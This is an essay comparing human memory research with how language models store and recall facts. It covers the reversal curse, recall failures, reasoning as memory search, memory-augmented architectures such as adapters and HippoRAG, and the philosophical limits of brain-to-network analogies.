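Calderon and colleagues judge from a model's behaviour whether it has stored a fact, which avoids the question of where the fact is stored. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

Two tasks tested whether a model had encoded the fact. Both supplied the start of the Wikipedia article, which describes the band's origins and names its other members. In one task the text stopped just before Paterson's name, and in the other it was followed by a question about him. Four plain questions then tested recall without the passage. Two asked who the bassist was, and two asked which band Paterson had formed with three members of Friends Again.

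The models answered everything eight times. A fact counted as encoded if a model was right more than half the time on at least one of the two passage tasks, and as known if it was right more than half the time on all four plain questions. The table gives percentages of all the facts:

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
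| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had therefore encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They could not directly recall 26 to 34%, and even with reasoning they could not recall 11 to 12%.

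Larger Gemma models recalled more of the facts they had encoded. The recall failures in the last column fell from 91% of encoded facts in the smallest model to 41% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude that greater size improves storage more than recall, because these failures rise with size as a share of all facts. But small models store few facts, so they have few that they could fail to recall.

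Page popularity affected recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. Some of this contrast may arise because the encoding tasks are too easy for the model to show much difference. Even so, the model had stored many obscure facts that it could not produce when asked.

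### The test of storage is itself a cue

The passage cues the model, much as the printed category names cued Tulving and Pearlstone's pupils. "Encoded" therefore means that a model can produce the fact when given a generous cue. A model that fails both passage tasks may still hold the fact but need a different cue.

The passage could also make a fact look stored when the model has only guessed it. The researchers chose facts that should be hard to guess, and did not let the models reason during these tasks. The smallest Gemma completed only 14% of the tasks, so the passages rarely reveal the answer, although a larger model might guess better from the same clues. Researchers could estimate how often models guess correctly by using passages about events after the models' training.

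The scoring rule also widens the gap between encoded and known facts, because a model has to pass only one of two encoding tasks but all four knowledge tasks. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, 99% of facts would count as encoded but only 66% as known. Real results are not independent, so the effect should be smaller, but the rule still matters. GPT-5 knew about 65% of its encoded facts under the full rule, and 83% if only the two questions about the later name in the passage counted.

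Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference, in any of 104 tests, between questions that kept the passage's phrases and more natural versions, although the encoding specificity principle might suggest that repeating the source's words would help. The passage may help because it adds details that single out the answer, as Nairne's account of human recall would predict. But many of these facts probably appear on the web in several wordings, so a natural question may also match something in the training text. Rewriting the whole passage in new words, with the same details, would help separate the two explanations.

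### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't answer questions that start from B. For example, they trained models on the invented fact that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. The models could then produce the film's title when given Barrington's name, but not her name when given the title.

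A linear associative memory has the same limitation. Weights that map the key "Daphne Barrington" to a value for the film do not map the film back to Barrington. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer, training only on forward facts leaves the weights needed for the reverse facts at zero. A Hopfield network avoids this problem because its connections are equally strong in both directions.

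*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the names in a statement is not always a fair test. "Plato taught Aristotle" implies that Aristotle was Plato's pupil, not that Aristotle taught Plato.

Changing the training can reduce the reversal curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared ordinary next-token training with methods that hide words and have the model fill them in using the text on both sides. Models with ordinary training got almost none of the reversed facts right. On the invented celebrities, a BERT model trained to fill in hidden words reached 86%, and a Gemma model trained with a related method reached 45%. Accuracy fell to zero when training never required the models to predict the name that came first in a fact.

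Even the successful models seemed to learn a fact and its reverse as two separate facts rather than as one fact that works both ways. In their feed-forward layers, the activations for the two directions were far apart, and a simple classifier often could not tell such a pair from two different facts. The two directions may still be linked in a more complicated way.

The reversal curse now has a modest effect on large commercial models. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts encoded in its weights when the question followed the order of the passage and 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning reduced the gap from nine percentage points to two. The gap is probably much smaller than it is for invented facts because the web often states real facts in both orders.

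In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions and fail only at recall. But the answer options weaken that inference, because when "Love and Money" is one of them, the model can use the band's name as a cue for Paterson, the direction it learned.

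### How people compare

People who memorise pairs of unrelated words usually recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. Michael Kahana reported in 2002 that, for a given pair, success in one direction also strongly predicted success in the other, as if people had stored the pair as a single unit. With longer lists, however, people tend to recall items in forward order, and almost everyone finds it hard to recite the alphabet backwards.

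In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland gave people and models the same true-or-false statements to learn, such as "Einstein is better than Lincoln", which ranked five famous Americans by invented chess ability. Each pair of names always appeared in the same order. Of 72 people, 54 learned the statements well enough to continue, and these 54 judged original, reversed and indirect comparisons with about 88% accuracy. Three models with 67 to 70 billion weights learned the statements perfectly through extra training but did no better than chance on the reversed comparisons.

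Both names were present in every statement, so a model can fail on a reversed fact even when the statement includes the answer. The models did much better when the learned statements were in the prompt.

Symmetrical associations explain only part of the human advantage. About half the people said they had kept a full ranking in mind while learning, so some had reorganised the material before anyone asked them to reverse it. People who used a ranking at the test did almost perfectly on every type of question. The others did worse, especially when they had to combine several statements, and took longer over reversed ones.

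Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, see the reversal curse as part of a wider difference between animals and models. In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were not thirsty explored a maze and ignored the water, but went straight to it when they were thirsty later. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training stores information in a form tied to the task at hand, so a model often can't use it for a different task. They propose retrieving the original text into the prompt, where models reverse facts easily.

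### Recognising an answer before producing it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts to trace how models learn to produce and verify facts. One invented fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could verify that Hoibalbali was the cure before they could name it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure much faster than the ability to verify it. Some of what looks like forgetting in a model may therefore be loss of access to knowledge it still has.

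People also usually find recognition easier than recall, but Tulving and Thomson's participants often did worse at recognition because that test lacked the cue they had studied. Davidson and colleagues' verification questions include both the disease's name and the answer, so they give the model more help than recall questions do. A closer match to the human experiment would show the model "Hoibalbali" without naming the disease.

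Verification is also an imperfect sign of knowledge. When the researchers retrained models with a new cure in place of the old one, the models named only the new cure but often accepted both. Accepting an answer may show only that the combination appeared in the model's training data.

Tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 suggest that the gap also depends on how much text covers a fact. Both models could produce and verify recent share prices, which many websites report. For less widely reported facts, such as older basketball scores, they could often verify an answer they could not produce. For winning lottery numbers, they never became fully reliable at either task.

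### Combining facts from separate texts

A single question may require two facts that never appeared together in training. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to combine the facts that she was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won that year. Evans calls it out-of-context reasoning when the model answers without first writing down the year, because the steps do not appear in the prompt.

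The term also covers patterns that a model infers during training. Researchers trained a model to make risky financial choices, using data that never included the word "risk", and it then described itself as risk-loving. Evans notes that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it, so they look for questions unlikely to have appeared in training. Lampinen and colleagues add that models usually do this kind of reasoning poorly in absolute terms.

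Out-of-context reasoning shows that a prompt can draw out knowledge without resembling any one training text. Taylor Swift's name may cue her birth year, 1989, inside the network, and 1989 may then cue Cela, who won that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. To do this in a single pass, the network has to retrieve the year early enough for later layers to use it. However, earlier research cited by Ravfogel and colleagues suggests that models sometimes reach the answer more directly, with no sign of the intermediate step.

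Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, to follow such chains without writing out the steps, a model needs either enough weights to look up every fact along the way or embeddings large enough to hold the end of every possible chain. With ten relations and three steps, each subject has 1,000 possible chains. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, a one-layer transformer with much smaller embeddings is enough, because each step requires recalling only one fact from a new cue.

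### Is step-by-step reasoning a memory search?

Reasoning also helps with questions that need only one fact. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not directly recall, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly improves access to stored facts. But when the Gemma models were asked to think step by step, they more often got at least one answer right but became less consistent, so they may simply have tried more answers.

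A person who forgets a name may think of related people or places until one of them brings it back. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found something similar in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it succeeded after listing the kings in order. The researchers then took the facts from its reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model again named the right king, but meaningless text of similar length did not help. Across two sets of 1,000 questions, lists of related facts also helped more than meaningless text.

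But accuracy also rose when the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, from 20.6 to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7 to 55.4% on the other. This filler contains no clue to the answer and only gives the model more tokens over which to compute, so part of the benefit of reasoning doesn't come from the cues it writes down. Beyond a certain length, adding more filler made recall worse.

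People also check what they recall as part of controlling retrieval, but the evidence that models do this is weaker. On one set of questions, 71% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, but only 32% were right when at least one was false. Harder questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The model evidently failed to catch many of its own mistakes.

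Training can improve recall without making a model's written reasoning look more like a search. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model, for correct answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 60% to 70%. Its reasoning grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and the trained model often reached the right answer sooner. The useful search may happen in the activations rather than in the written reasoning, or training may have made a search less necessary.

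Three experiments would provide better evidence of a controlled search. Researchers could replace the facts in a model's reasoning with others that are equally relevant but fit several answers. Recall should fall if the model searches by cues, but change little if the reasoning helps only by adding computation. They could also insert a plausible wrong answer halfway through the reasoning and see whether the model rejects it and tries different cues. Finally, they could look for parts of the network whose removal impairs answers to plain questions but spares recall from the original passage, as frontal damage impairs free recall more than recognition.

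## Do models with a separate memory store recall more like people?

A separate memory store helps a model reuse past experience for new purposes, and some models with such a store also have human-like weaknesses. But any store that returned the right information would produce most of the gains, so the gains are weak evidence that the model recalls as people do.

Designers of models with a separate memory store usually start from the theory of complementary learning systems, which pairs a fast-learning hippocampus with a slow-learning cortex. *The AI Hippocampus* extends this theory, matching the neocortex with a model's weights, the hippocampus with an external store, and the prefrontal cortex with the memory an AI agent uses to plan and carry out tasks. The survey offers this mapping as a way to compare systems, so evidence that they recall more like people has to come from experiments on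 particular systems.

### Knowledge tied to its task

Lampinen and colleagues treat the reversal curse as a failure of latent learning, which means learning something that the current task doesn't require but a later one might. Suppose a model reads "Plato taught Aristotle" during training and has to answer "Who did Plato teach?" Training adjusts the weights to make "Aristotle" more likely after that question, but not to make "Plato" more likely when someone asks who taught Aristotle. The model has learned from other texts how to reverse a statement, so it needs only the sentence itself to answer the second question.

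To test this, they trained small transformers from scratch on artificial texts. One set used 4,096 codebooks, each with a name and a list that paired 40 input symbols with output symbols. The model was trained on every full list and on examples of encoded messages, but for some codebooks, certain symbols in the list never appeared in those examples. The trained model could recite the list and could use those symbols when the list was in the prompt. Without the list, its accuracy on messages made of those symbols was close to zero.

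Another set contained 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented things, such as "dax are fiercer than fep". The model was also trained on the reverse of 19,800 of them ("fep are meeker than dax"), but it still got almost none of the remaining 200 reversals right.

The researchers then added an oracle, a procedure that always finds a relevant past example and puts it in the prompt. In most tests the oracle also added irrelevant examples, for a total of three to seven. Models that had the oracle during both training and testing did well on the unpractised symbols and the missing reversals. Irrelevant examples alone did not help, and neither did training on more text at each step, so the benefit came from the content of the relevant example.

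The models also had to learn how to use what the oracle gave them. Some training texts contained a fact together with its reverse, or a codebook's list together with a message. Models trained without these texts reached only about 12% on the missing reversals and 6% on the unpractised symbols, even with the oracle.

A maze task came closer to the old experiments on rats. Each maze contained 20 objects. An agent practised finding 15 of them, passing the other five many times on the way, and then had to find one of those five. Retrieving past trips through the maze helped both an agent that learned by trial and error and one that learned by imitating the best routes. But both still did much worse on the unpractised objects than on the practised ones.

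The imitating agent also needed a lot of help from its oracle. The researchers had to select past trips through the same maze that began at or near the agent's current position and included the target object. The other agent generalised poorly, even with retrieval, when the researchers trained it on 100 mazes instead of 3,072.

Models can sometimes recall facts from their weights alone. In texts closer to ordinary language, a model could work out that eagles have wings because eagles are birds and other birds have wings. When the texts had many such associations, models without the oracle handled even reversed facts fairly well. Retrieval helped more when the researchers removed these clues, though less than it had with the codebooks.

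### What the oracle leaves out

The oracle doesn't have to recall anything, because the experimenters have already decided which experience is relevant. A person has only a cue, which may bring back the wrong event or nothing at all. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately avoided this problem. Their results show what a system can do once it has the right memory, but someone who looked up the right record for it could provide the same benefit.

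The evidence from animals is also mixed. In 1968, Daniel Kimble and Ernest Greene found no latent learning in rats with hippocampal damage, but later studies suggest that some forms of it survive such damage.

Choosing which memory to retrieve may be hardest when latent learning matters most. "Who taught Aristotle?" shares two words with "Plato taught Aristotle", so a simple search could find the sentence. But an agent looking for a red sphere may need its memory of a trip to a blue pyramid, when it happened to pass the sphere. If it searches for trips with the same goal, it will miss that memory.

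Developers can avoid the search by adding reversed facts and other implications to the training data, but they then have to guess which questions people will ask. Lampinen and colleagues expect the two approaches to work best together.

### Better indexes for documents

HippoRAG, which Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies hippocampal indexing theory to document search. A language model extracts names and relations from a collection of documents and links them in a graph, which serves as the index. To answer a question, the system starts from the names in the question and follows links to other names and the passages that contain them. If one document gives a composer's birthplace and another gives the same town as a chemist's birthplace, the graph connects the composer to the chemist through that town.

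The designers borrowed the separation of index and content, which is clearly useful when no single document holds the answer. But the search uses a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. The system's success therefore supports linked indexes in general and is not evidence that the hippocampus searches this way.

*Human-Inspired Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* uses a different idea, that people divide continuous experience into events. Its system splits a long text into episodes, partly at points where the model gave the next words a low probability, and stores each episode separately. This lets the model handle far longer texts than it otherwise could, without further training.

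### A separate set of weights for each memory

In *Memorization and Knowledge Injection in Gated LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) consider external memory stores to be more like a person's surroundings than like long-term memory. They put new memories into the model's weights instead, because the brain stores lasting memories by changing its connections.

Their system leaves the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each memory. It saves a key for each memory, computed from the model's activations for the text. When asked a question, the system compares the question's activations with the keys and switches on the adapters whose keys match best.

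They taught the model 50 short descriptions of events, one after another, and then asked questions about them. Each description was about 42 words long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Fictional events | Events from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining all the weights on each memory in turn | 12.6 | 17.9 |
| One adapter per memory | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| One adapter per memory, writing out the story before answering | 80.7 | 84.7 |
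| Searching the original texts | 82.6 | 88.8 |

Separate adapters largely prevented new memories from overwriting old ones. In complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus solves this overwriting problem. The adapters also protected the model's existing knowledge. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 62.6% to 61.8% with adapters, but to 55.7% when the researchers retrained all the weights.

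Writing out the story first improved the answers, although the adapter held the same information either way. This supports Lampinen and colleagues' claim that models use information more flexibly when it is in the prompt. The ordinary text search, which Pan and colleagues consider the least like human memory, did best, so better performance is a poor guide to which system is more like a brain.

The system is also less like the brain than its use of weights suggests. It finds memories through a separate list of keys, much as a document search does, and it gives each memory its own adapter, whereas memories in the hippocampus share cells and connections.

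### How much one adapter can hold

In *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026) calculate the longest episode a single adapter can store. They compare the pretrained model with the neocortex and the adapter with an engram in the hippocampus. In their theory, an episode is a text and each "event" is one token. The adapter has to make the model produce the tokens in the right order, starting from a cue.

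If the adapter gets no help from the pretrained weights, its capacity is approximately:

P/N ≈ R ÷ (2 log(M/N))

P is the number of events in the episode, and N is the number of units in the model's layer that the adapter can influence. M is the number of possible events, which for a language model is the size of its vocabulary. R is the adapter's rank, the number of channels through which it passes information. The logarithm is natural.

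An adapter with R = 2 and N = 800, in a Llama model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, can hold about 160 events. M/N is about 160.3 and its logarithm is 5.08, so P/N is 2 ÷ 10.15, or about 0.197, and multiplying by 800 gives the capacity. Doubling the rank would double this capacity, while doubling the vocabulary would reduce it only to about 140, so a small adapter can choose among a very large number of possible events.

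The formula becomes accurate only as P, N and M all grow very large and M is many times larger than N. Its errors shrink slowly, so it is only a rough guide at realistic sizes. Stepanyants and colleagues also derived fuller equations, which agree closely with their simulations. These equations predict that an adapter with about 750 units can store a story of 600 tokens. Such a story has only about 300 different tokens, and repeated tokens take up no extra room in this version of the theory. For the same adapter, the simple formula predicts room for only about 150 different tokens, half as many.

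The same stories needed far fewer units, about 120 to 200, when the pretrained weights helped, because the model could already predict much of the text. In the sentence "I went to the grocery store yesterday after work to buy oat milk", the model correctly predicted "store" after "grocery" but predicted "meal" after "oat", which the adapter had to correct. A person who knows how shopping trips usually go may likewise need to remember only the unusual parts of one.

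The adapter's activity was stronger for tokens to which the pretrained model had given a lower probability. Stepanyants and colleagues point out that the human hippocampus also responds more to an unexpected outcome when it violates a stronger prediction. This similarity supports the analogy better than a high score would, because nobody designed the adapter to behave this way. But any system that stores corrections to existing predictions would need larger corrections for larger errors, so the brain and the adapter could both do this and still store and find memories differently.

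The adapter's recall is also unlike a person's. Language models normally choose each token with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.04, the adapted model reproduced the first 50 tokens of one story exactly. At 0.3 it began correctly and then drifted, and at 0.5 it went wrong after the first word. Once it had left the stored text, it produced nonsense. People rarely remember 600 tokens word for word, but someone who forgets a story's exact wording can usually continue in their own words.

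The theory covers only one episode at a time, so it doesn't explain how a system should choose among thousands of adapters. Stepanyants and colleagues suggest that merging an adapter into the main weights could imitate systems consolidation, the transfer of memories to the cortex. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* simulates a similar transfer by training a language model on stories from a "model hippocampus", then tests what the language model can recall without that store.

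### Learning what to search for

The prefrontal cortex helps people search for memories that suit their goals. In *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization*, Zheng, Wolf and colleagues (2025) built an artificial agent with a component that plays this role. The agent looks for a hidden target in a small maze, where it can see only the squares around it and a code that identifies the maze. About half the time it explores a new maze, and otherwise it returns to one of five recent ones. After each attempt, it stores a snapshot of its working memory as a value, paired with a key.

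In Zheng and colleagues' first experiment, the agent searched its store using what it could currently see. It found the target in fewer steps when a maze had the same code on the return visit than when the code had changed. The researchers relate this to the encoding specificity principle, but the result was almost inevitable because the agent's search works by comparing the codes.

They then changed every code by the same fixed rule between the two visits, so the right memory no longer looked like the current maze. A "prefrontal" network learned to produce the queries and keys. With this network, the agent reached the target in fewer steps than one that searched memory by appearance or one that received random memories. This begins to address the problem that Lampinen's oracle avoided, although the agent had to learn only one fixed rule.

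When the agent's two possible goals alternated during exploration, it learned to find the right memories for only one of them. It learned to do so for both when it explored for one goal at a time. Zheng and colleagues note that people can also benefit from practising tasks in blocks.

Memory sometimes made the agent worse at solving mazes. In new mazes, an agent with useful memories of other mazes took more steps than one without a memory store. The researchers compare this to proactive interference, in which old memories make it harder for people to learn something similar. But the agent's store, like an attention head, always returns a blend of its contents, even when none of them are relevant. The researchers have begun to test a gate that lets the agent ignore its store.

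Without its prefrontal part, the agent did well when the maze supplied a matching cue and badly when the agent had to construct one. People with frontal damage also do better on memory tests that give them good cues. The resemblance is suggestive, but the researchers designed the second task, where the agent had to construct the cue, so that a search by appearance would fail. They also say that the model's connections don't strictly correspond to pathways in the brain. The model's prefrontal part learns queries and keys, as every attention head in a transformer does.

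Chateau-Laurent and Alexandre, in *The Opportunistic PFC* (2022), followed the anatomy more closely. They built a network with layers named after the parts of the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, and gave it a task based on the rat experiments by Navawongse and Eichenbaum and by Peters and colleagues. The network had to choose the rewarded object from each of eight pairs, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The right choice depended on which of two rooms the network was in. The researchers sent the room signal to different layers and compared the network's accuracy.

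| Where the room signal enters | Median accuracy | Do prefrontal signals reach this area in the brain? |
|---|---|---|
| Entorhinal cortex, input layer | 66.9% | Yes |
| Dentate gyrus | 78.2% | Yes |
| CA3 | 82.9% | Apparently not |
| CA1 | 85.0% | Yes |
| Entorhinal cortex, output layer | 85.7% | Yes |
| CA1 and the output layer together | 90.0% | Yes |

Accuracy was highest when the signal entered at CA1 and the output layer, which both receive prefrontal signals in the brain. Chateau-Laurent and Alexandre suggest that this explains why the brain is wired as it is, but the table only partly supports them. The brain also sends prefrontal signals to the two areas where they helped the network least, and apparently sends none to CA3, where they helped more. In their favour, the second-best arrangement added the input layer to CA1 and the output layer, so a signal that helps little by itself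 may do no harm in combination.

The advantage of late signals may also have little to do with the hippocampus, because a signal that enters near the end of any layered network passes through fewer layers before it affects the answer. Comparing the network with one of the same depth but without the hippocampal layout would show whether that layout matters. Chateau-Laurent and Alexandre call their results preliminary and propose testing the network on objects that look more alike and on memory for sequences.

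## When can a finding about the brain support a claim about a network?

A finding about the brain supports a claim about a network if the mechanism behind the finding also operates in the network. Researchers have not shown that the mechanism behind the effect of context on human recall does so. The human evidence gives good reasons to run particular experiments on language models, but it can't replace the results of those experiments.

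The argument from people to networks runs as follows:

1. Human recall depends on context.
2. Artificial networks store associations in the way the brain does.
3. Associative storage is what makes human recall depend on context.
4. A network's recall therefore depends on its prompt in the same way.

Human recall depends on context, although the cues people studied matter far more than the room they studied in. Networks store associations in a way that resembles some models of the brain, but the same description fits nearly every modern network, so the resemblance is weak. The analogy depends mostly on the claim that associative storage produces the effect of context on recall.

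### Is associative storage responsible?

Human memory involves more than stored associations. The hippocampus binds the parts of an event together, temporal context drifts from moment to moment, and the prefrontal cortex guides the search through memory. Any of these could make recall depend on context, and a language model may have none of them.

Gershman and colleagues describe an experiment by Winocur and colleagues in which rats learned to expect a shock in one box. A day later they froze in that box but not in a different one, and a week later they froze in both. Briefly returning them to the first box made them selective again, but this reminder did not work in rats with hippocampal damage. Those rats still had many associative connections in the cortex, so such connections are evidently not enough to restore selectivity.

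A defender of the argument can reply that the hippocampus is an associative memory. Gershman and colleagues think it stores the keys that the brain uses to find memories. If they are right, the damage removed the feature that brains and transformers share.

This reply doesn't apply to Navawongse and Eichenbaum's rats, which had an intact hippocampus but chose less well without a working prefrontal cortex. So they needed something besides associative storage to make full use of the room when choosing.

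How much this matters depends on what "in the same way" means. It may mean only that an item is easier to recall when the cue singles it out better. That tends to be true of any memory searched by content, and it follows from the network's equations, so nobody needs to study people to reach it. But it may also mean that networks show the human pattern, in which recalling one event also brings back events just before it and a person's goal helps determine which memory is recalled. Temporal context and prefrontal control are then essential, and a shared equation for storage does not include them.

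### What makes an analogy a good argument?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments. Two things are alike in some known respects, one of them has a further feature, and so the other plausibly has it too. John Maynard Keynes introduced terms for the parts of this comparison in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse developed the approach in the 1960s. For human and machine recall, the parts might look like this:

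| Part of the analogy | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Known similarities | People and models both confuse items that share a cue |
| Negative | Known differences | Experience changes a person's synapses, but a model's weights normally stay fixed during use |
| Neutral | Features of people that models may or may not share | Whether models choose between memories to suit a goal |

The negative part is large. Models also remember a prompt far better than people remember a list, as Wang and colleagues found.

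Adding up similarities and subtracting differences does not measure the strength of an argument from analogy. In an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

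Hesse therefore required a causal link between the known similarities and the feature inferred from them. She also rejected an analogy if the two things differed in some essential respect. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, but she thought this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

The philosopher Paul Bartha found Hesse's conditions too strict because good analogies in mathematics involve no causes. He requires a clear connection, of whatever kind suits the subject, between the known similarities and the feature being inferred. There must also be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the second case. For recall, the connection would be that associative storage produces the effect of context, and this claim is the weakest part of the argument.

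An analogy can be a good reason to test an idea even if it doesn't prove it. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was looking for drugs against muscle spasms among compounds chemically similar to morphine. One of them, meperidine (Demerol), made mice curl their tails into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did. Its resemblance to morphine was enough to justify the tests, but giving it to patients was justified by their results.

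### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Even if a model's recall matched human recall in every experiment, the match would not show that the model works like a brain. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, trace this mistaken inference to the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a model works as the brain does, it should behave as people do, but a model could also behave that way while working differently.

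One example is a pair of clocks with identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. Both show the time, but it would be silly to infer that the digital one needs winding because the clockwork one does. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) repeats a similar example from the philosopher Rosa Cao, in which two students pass an exam, one by understanding the subject and the other by cheating. The paper recommends looking for other information about a system's inner workings whenever its behaviour doesn't show how it works.

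Guest and Martin mainly criticise researchers who draw conclusions about brains from networks. Drawing conclusions about networks from brains has the same flaw. A clockwork clock and a digital clock both tell the time, but studying how one works doesn't show how the other does.

The philosopher John Norton argues that facts about the subject have to justify an analogy. If one sample of a chemical element melts at a certain temperature, we can expect other samples to melt at the same temperature. The same reasoning fails for wax, because different waxes contain different substances. Nobody yet knows whether brains and transformers are alike in the ways that would let a finding about one support a claim about the other.

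Matching behaviour is still good evidence for a shared mechanism when other plausible mechanisms would have produced different behaviour. But mismatches then have to count as evidence against one, and Guest and Martin complain that researchers rarely let them. When a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, researchers usually conclude that the network needs adjusting, not that it was a poor model of human vision. The same mistake is easy to make with induction heads. Some heads have attention scores that resemble the human recall curve, while the outputs of whole models mostly have a single spike, and a fair assessment has to include both.

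David Marr, whose model of the hippocampus described how a network could complete a memory, also proposed three levels of analysis that can make such comparisons more exact. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes its representations and the steps it takes, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models.

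Two systems can match at one level and differ at another. Two clocks, for example, can solve the same problem with different parts. Attention and a modern Hopfield network share a step of their algorithm, but that doesn't show what problem each one solves or what it is made of. Findings about hippocampal damage concern the implementation. To apply them to a language model, a researcher would have to work out what the damaged tissue was computing and then find that computation in the model.

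### Why the comparison is still useful

We can learn a lot about a system from the problem it has to solve, even if we know nothing about its parts. Ku and colleagues point out that the principles of aerodynamics help explain how birds fly. Anything that flies has to obey those principles, whatever its wings are made of.

The same approach works for language models, because engineers know what they trained the models to do. A model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 but 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It also decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

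Memory may impose shared demands of this kind. Any system that holds many similar items has to pick out one of them, so interference between items is likely in both brains and models. GPT-4.1 showed such interference in the test of the fan effect. But the approach also predicts differences, because nobody trained these models to remember what happened to them. There is little reason to expect them to have the features of human memory that serve that purpose.

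The comparison has also led to informative experiments, including two that *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* based on the encoding specificity principle. In the first, researchers moved attention keys or values between prompts that had the same structure and length but different answers. Moving only the values made models answer as if they had received the other prompt. This fits the idea that values hold the content of a memory, but attention passes on values by design, so the result is weak evidence that the models' memory resembles people's.

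The second experiment drew more on psychology. The researchers chose book passages that a model could continue word for word, and identified keywords, such as characters' names, that might act as retrieval cues. They then set the keys for those words to zero in selected attention heads, so that no other word could attend to them there, and did the same to randomly chosen words as a control. They report that the results support the idea that keywords act as cues. They took the idea for the experiment from Tulving's work, though an engineer could have thought of it without reading him.

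Experiments on models may also help researchers study the brain. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko calls language models a "candidate model organism" for research on language, the role mice or fruit flies play in other fields. Researchers can disable parts of a model without harming anyone, then compare its errors with those of people who have lost language after brain damage.

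### Borrowing experiments, not anatomy

In August 2026 Salehjahromi and colleagues proposed that such exchanges should "transfer experimental logic, not anatomical parts". They object to calling part of a model an artificial hippocampus just because it takes part in retrieval. They argue that the two fields can share questions about what to measure, when to intervene, how long an effect lasts and what else it disturbs.

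They think models are ahead of brains only in how easily researchers can intervene. A researcher can edit a model's weights, change its activations or rewrite its external store, and then run the same trial again. In rodents, researchers can control chosen groups of neurons, while in people they can usually affect only broad circuits. No one can yet delete a single memory from a model or a brain without affecting related knowledge.

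Salehjahromi and colleagues would therefore start with models, test the resulting ideas in animals and finally study people. For example, after engineers update a fact in a model, such as who runs a company, researchers could check whether the old name still appears in the early layers even when the model answers with the new one. If it does, they could test whether an old memory also returns briefly in the brain before a person gives the updated answer. Salehjahromi and colleagues warn against treating layers as moments in time, since a model runs through all its layers for every token it produces.

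The proposal includes no new data, and each step, from model to mouse and from mouse to person, is another analogy that needs its own support. It still improves on matching parts by name, because an experiment can prove it wrong.

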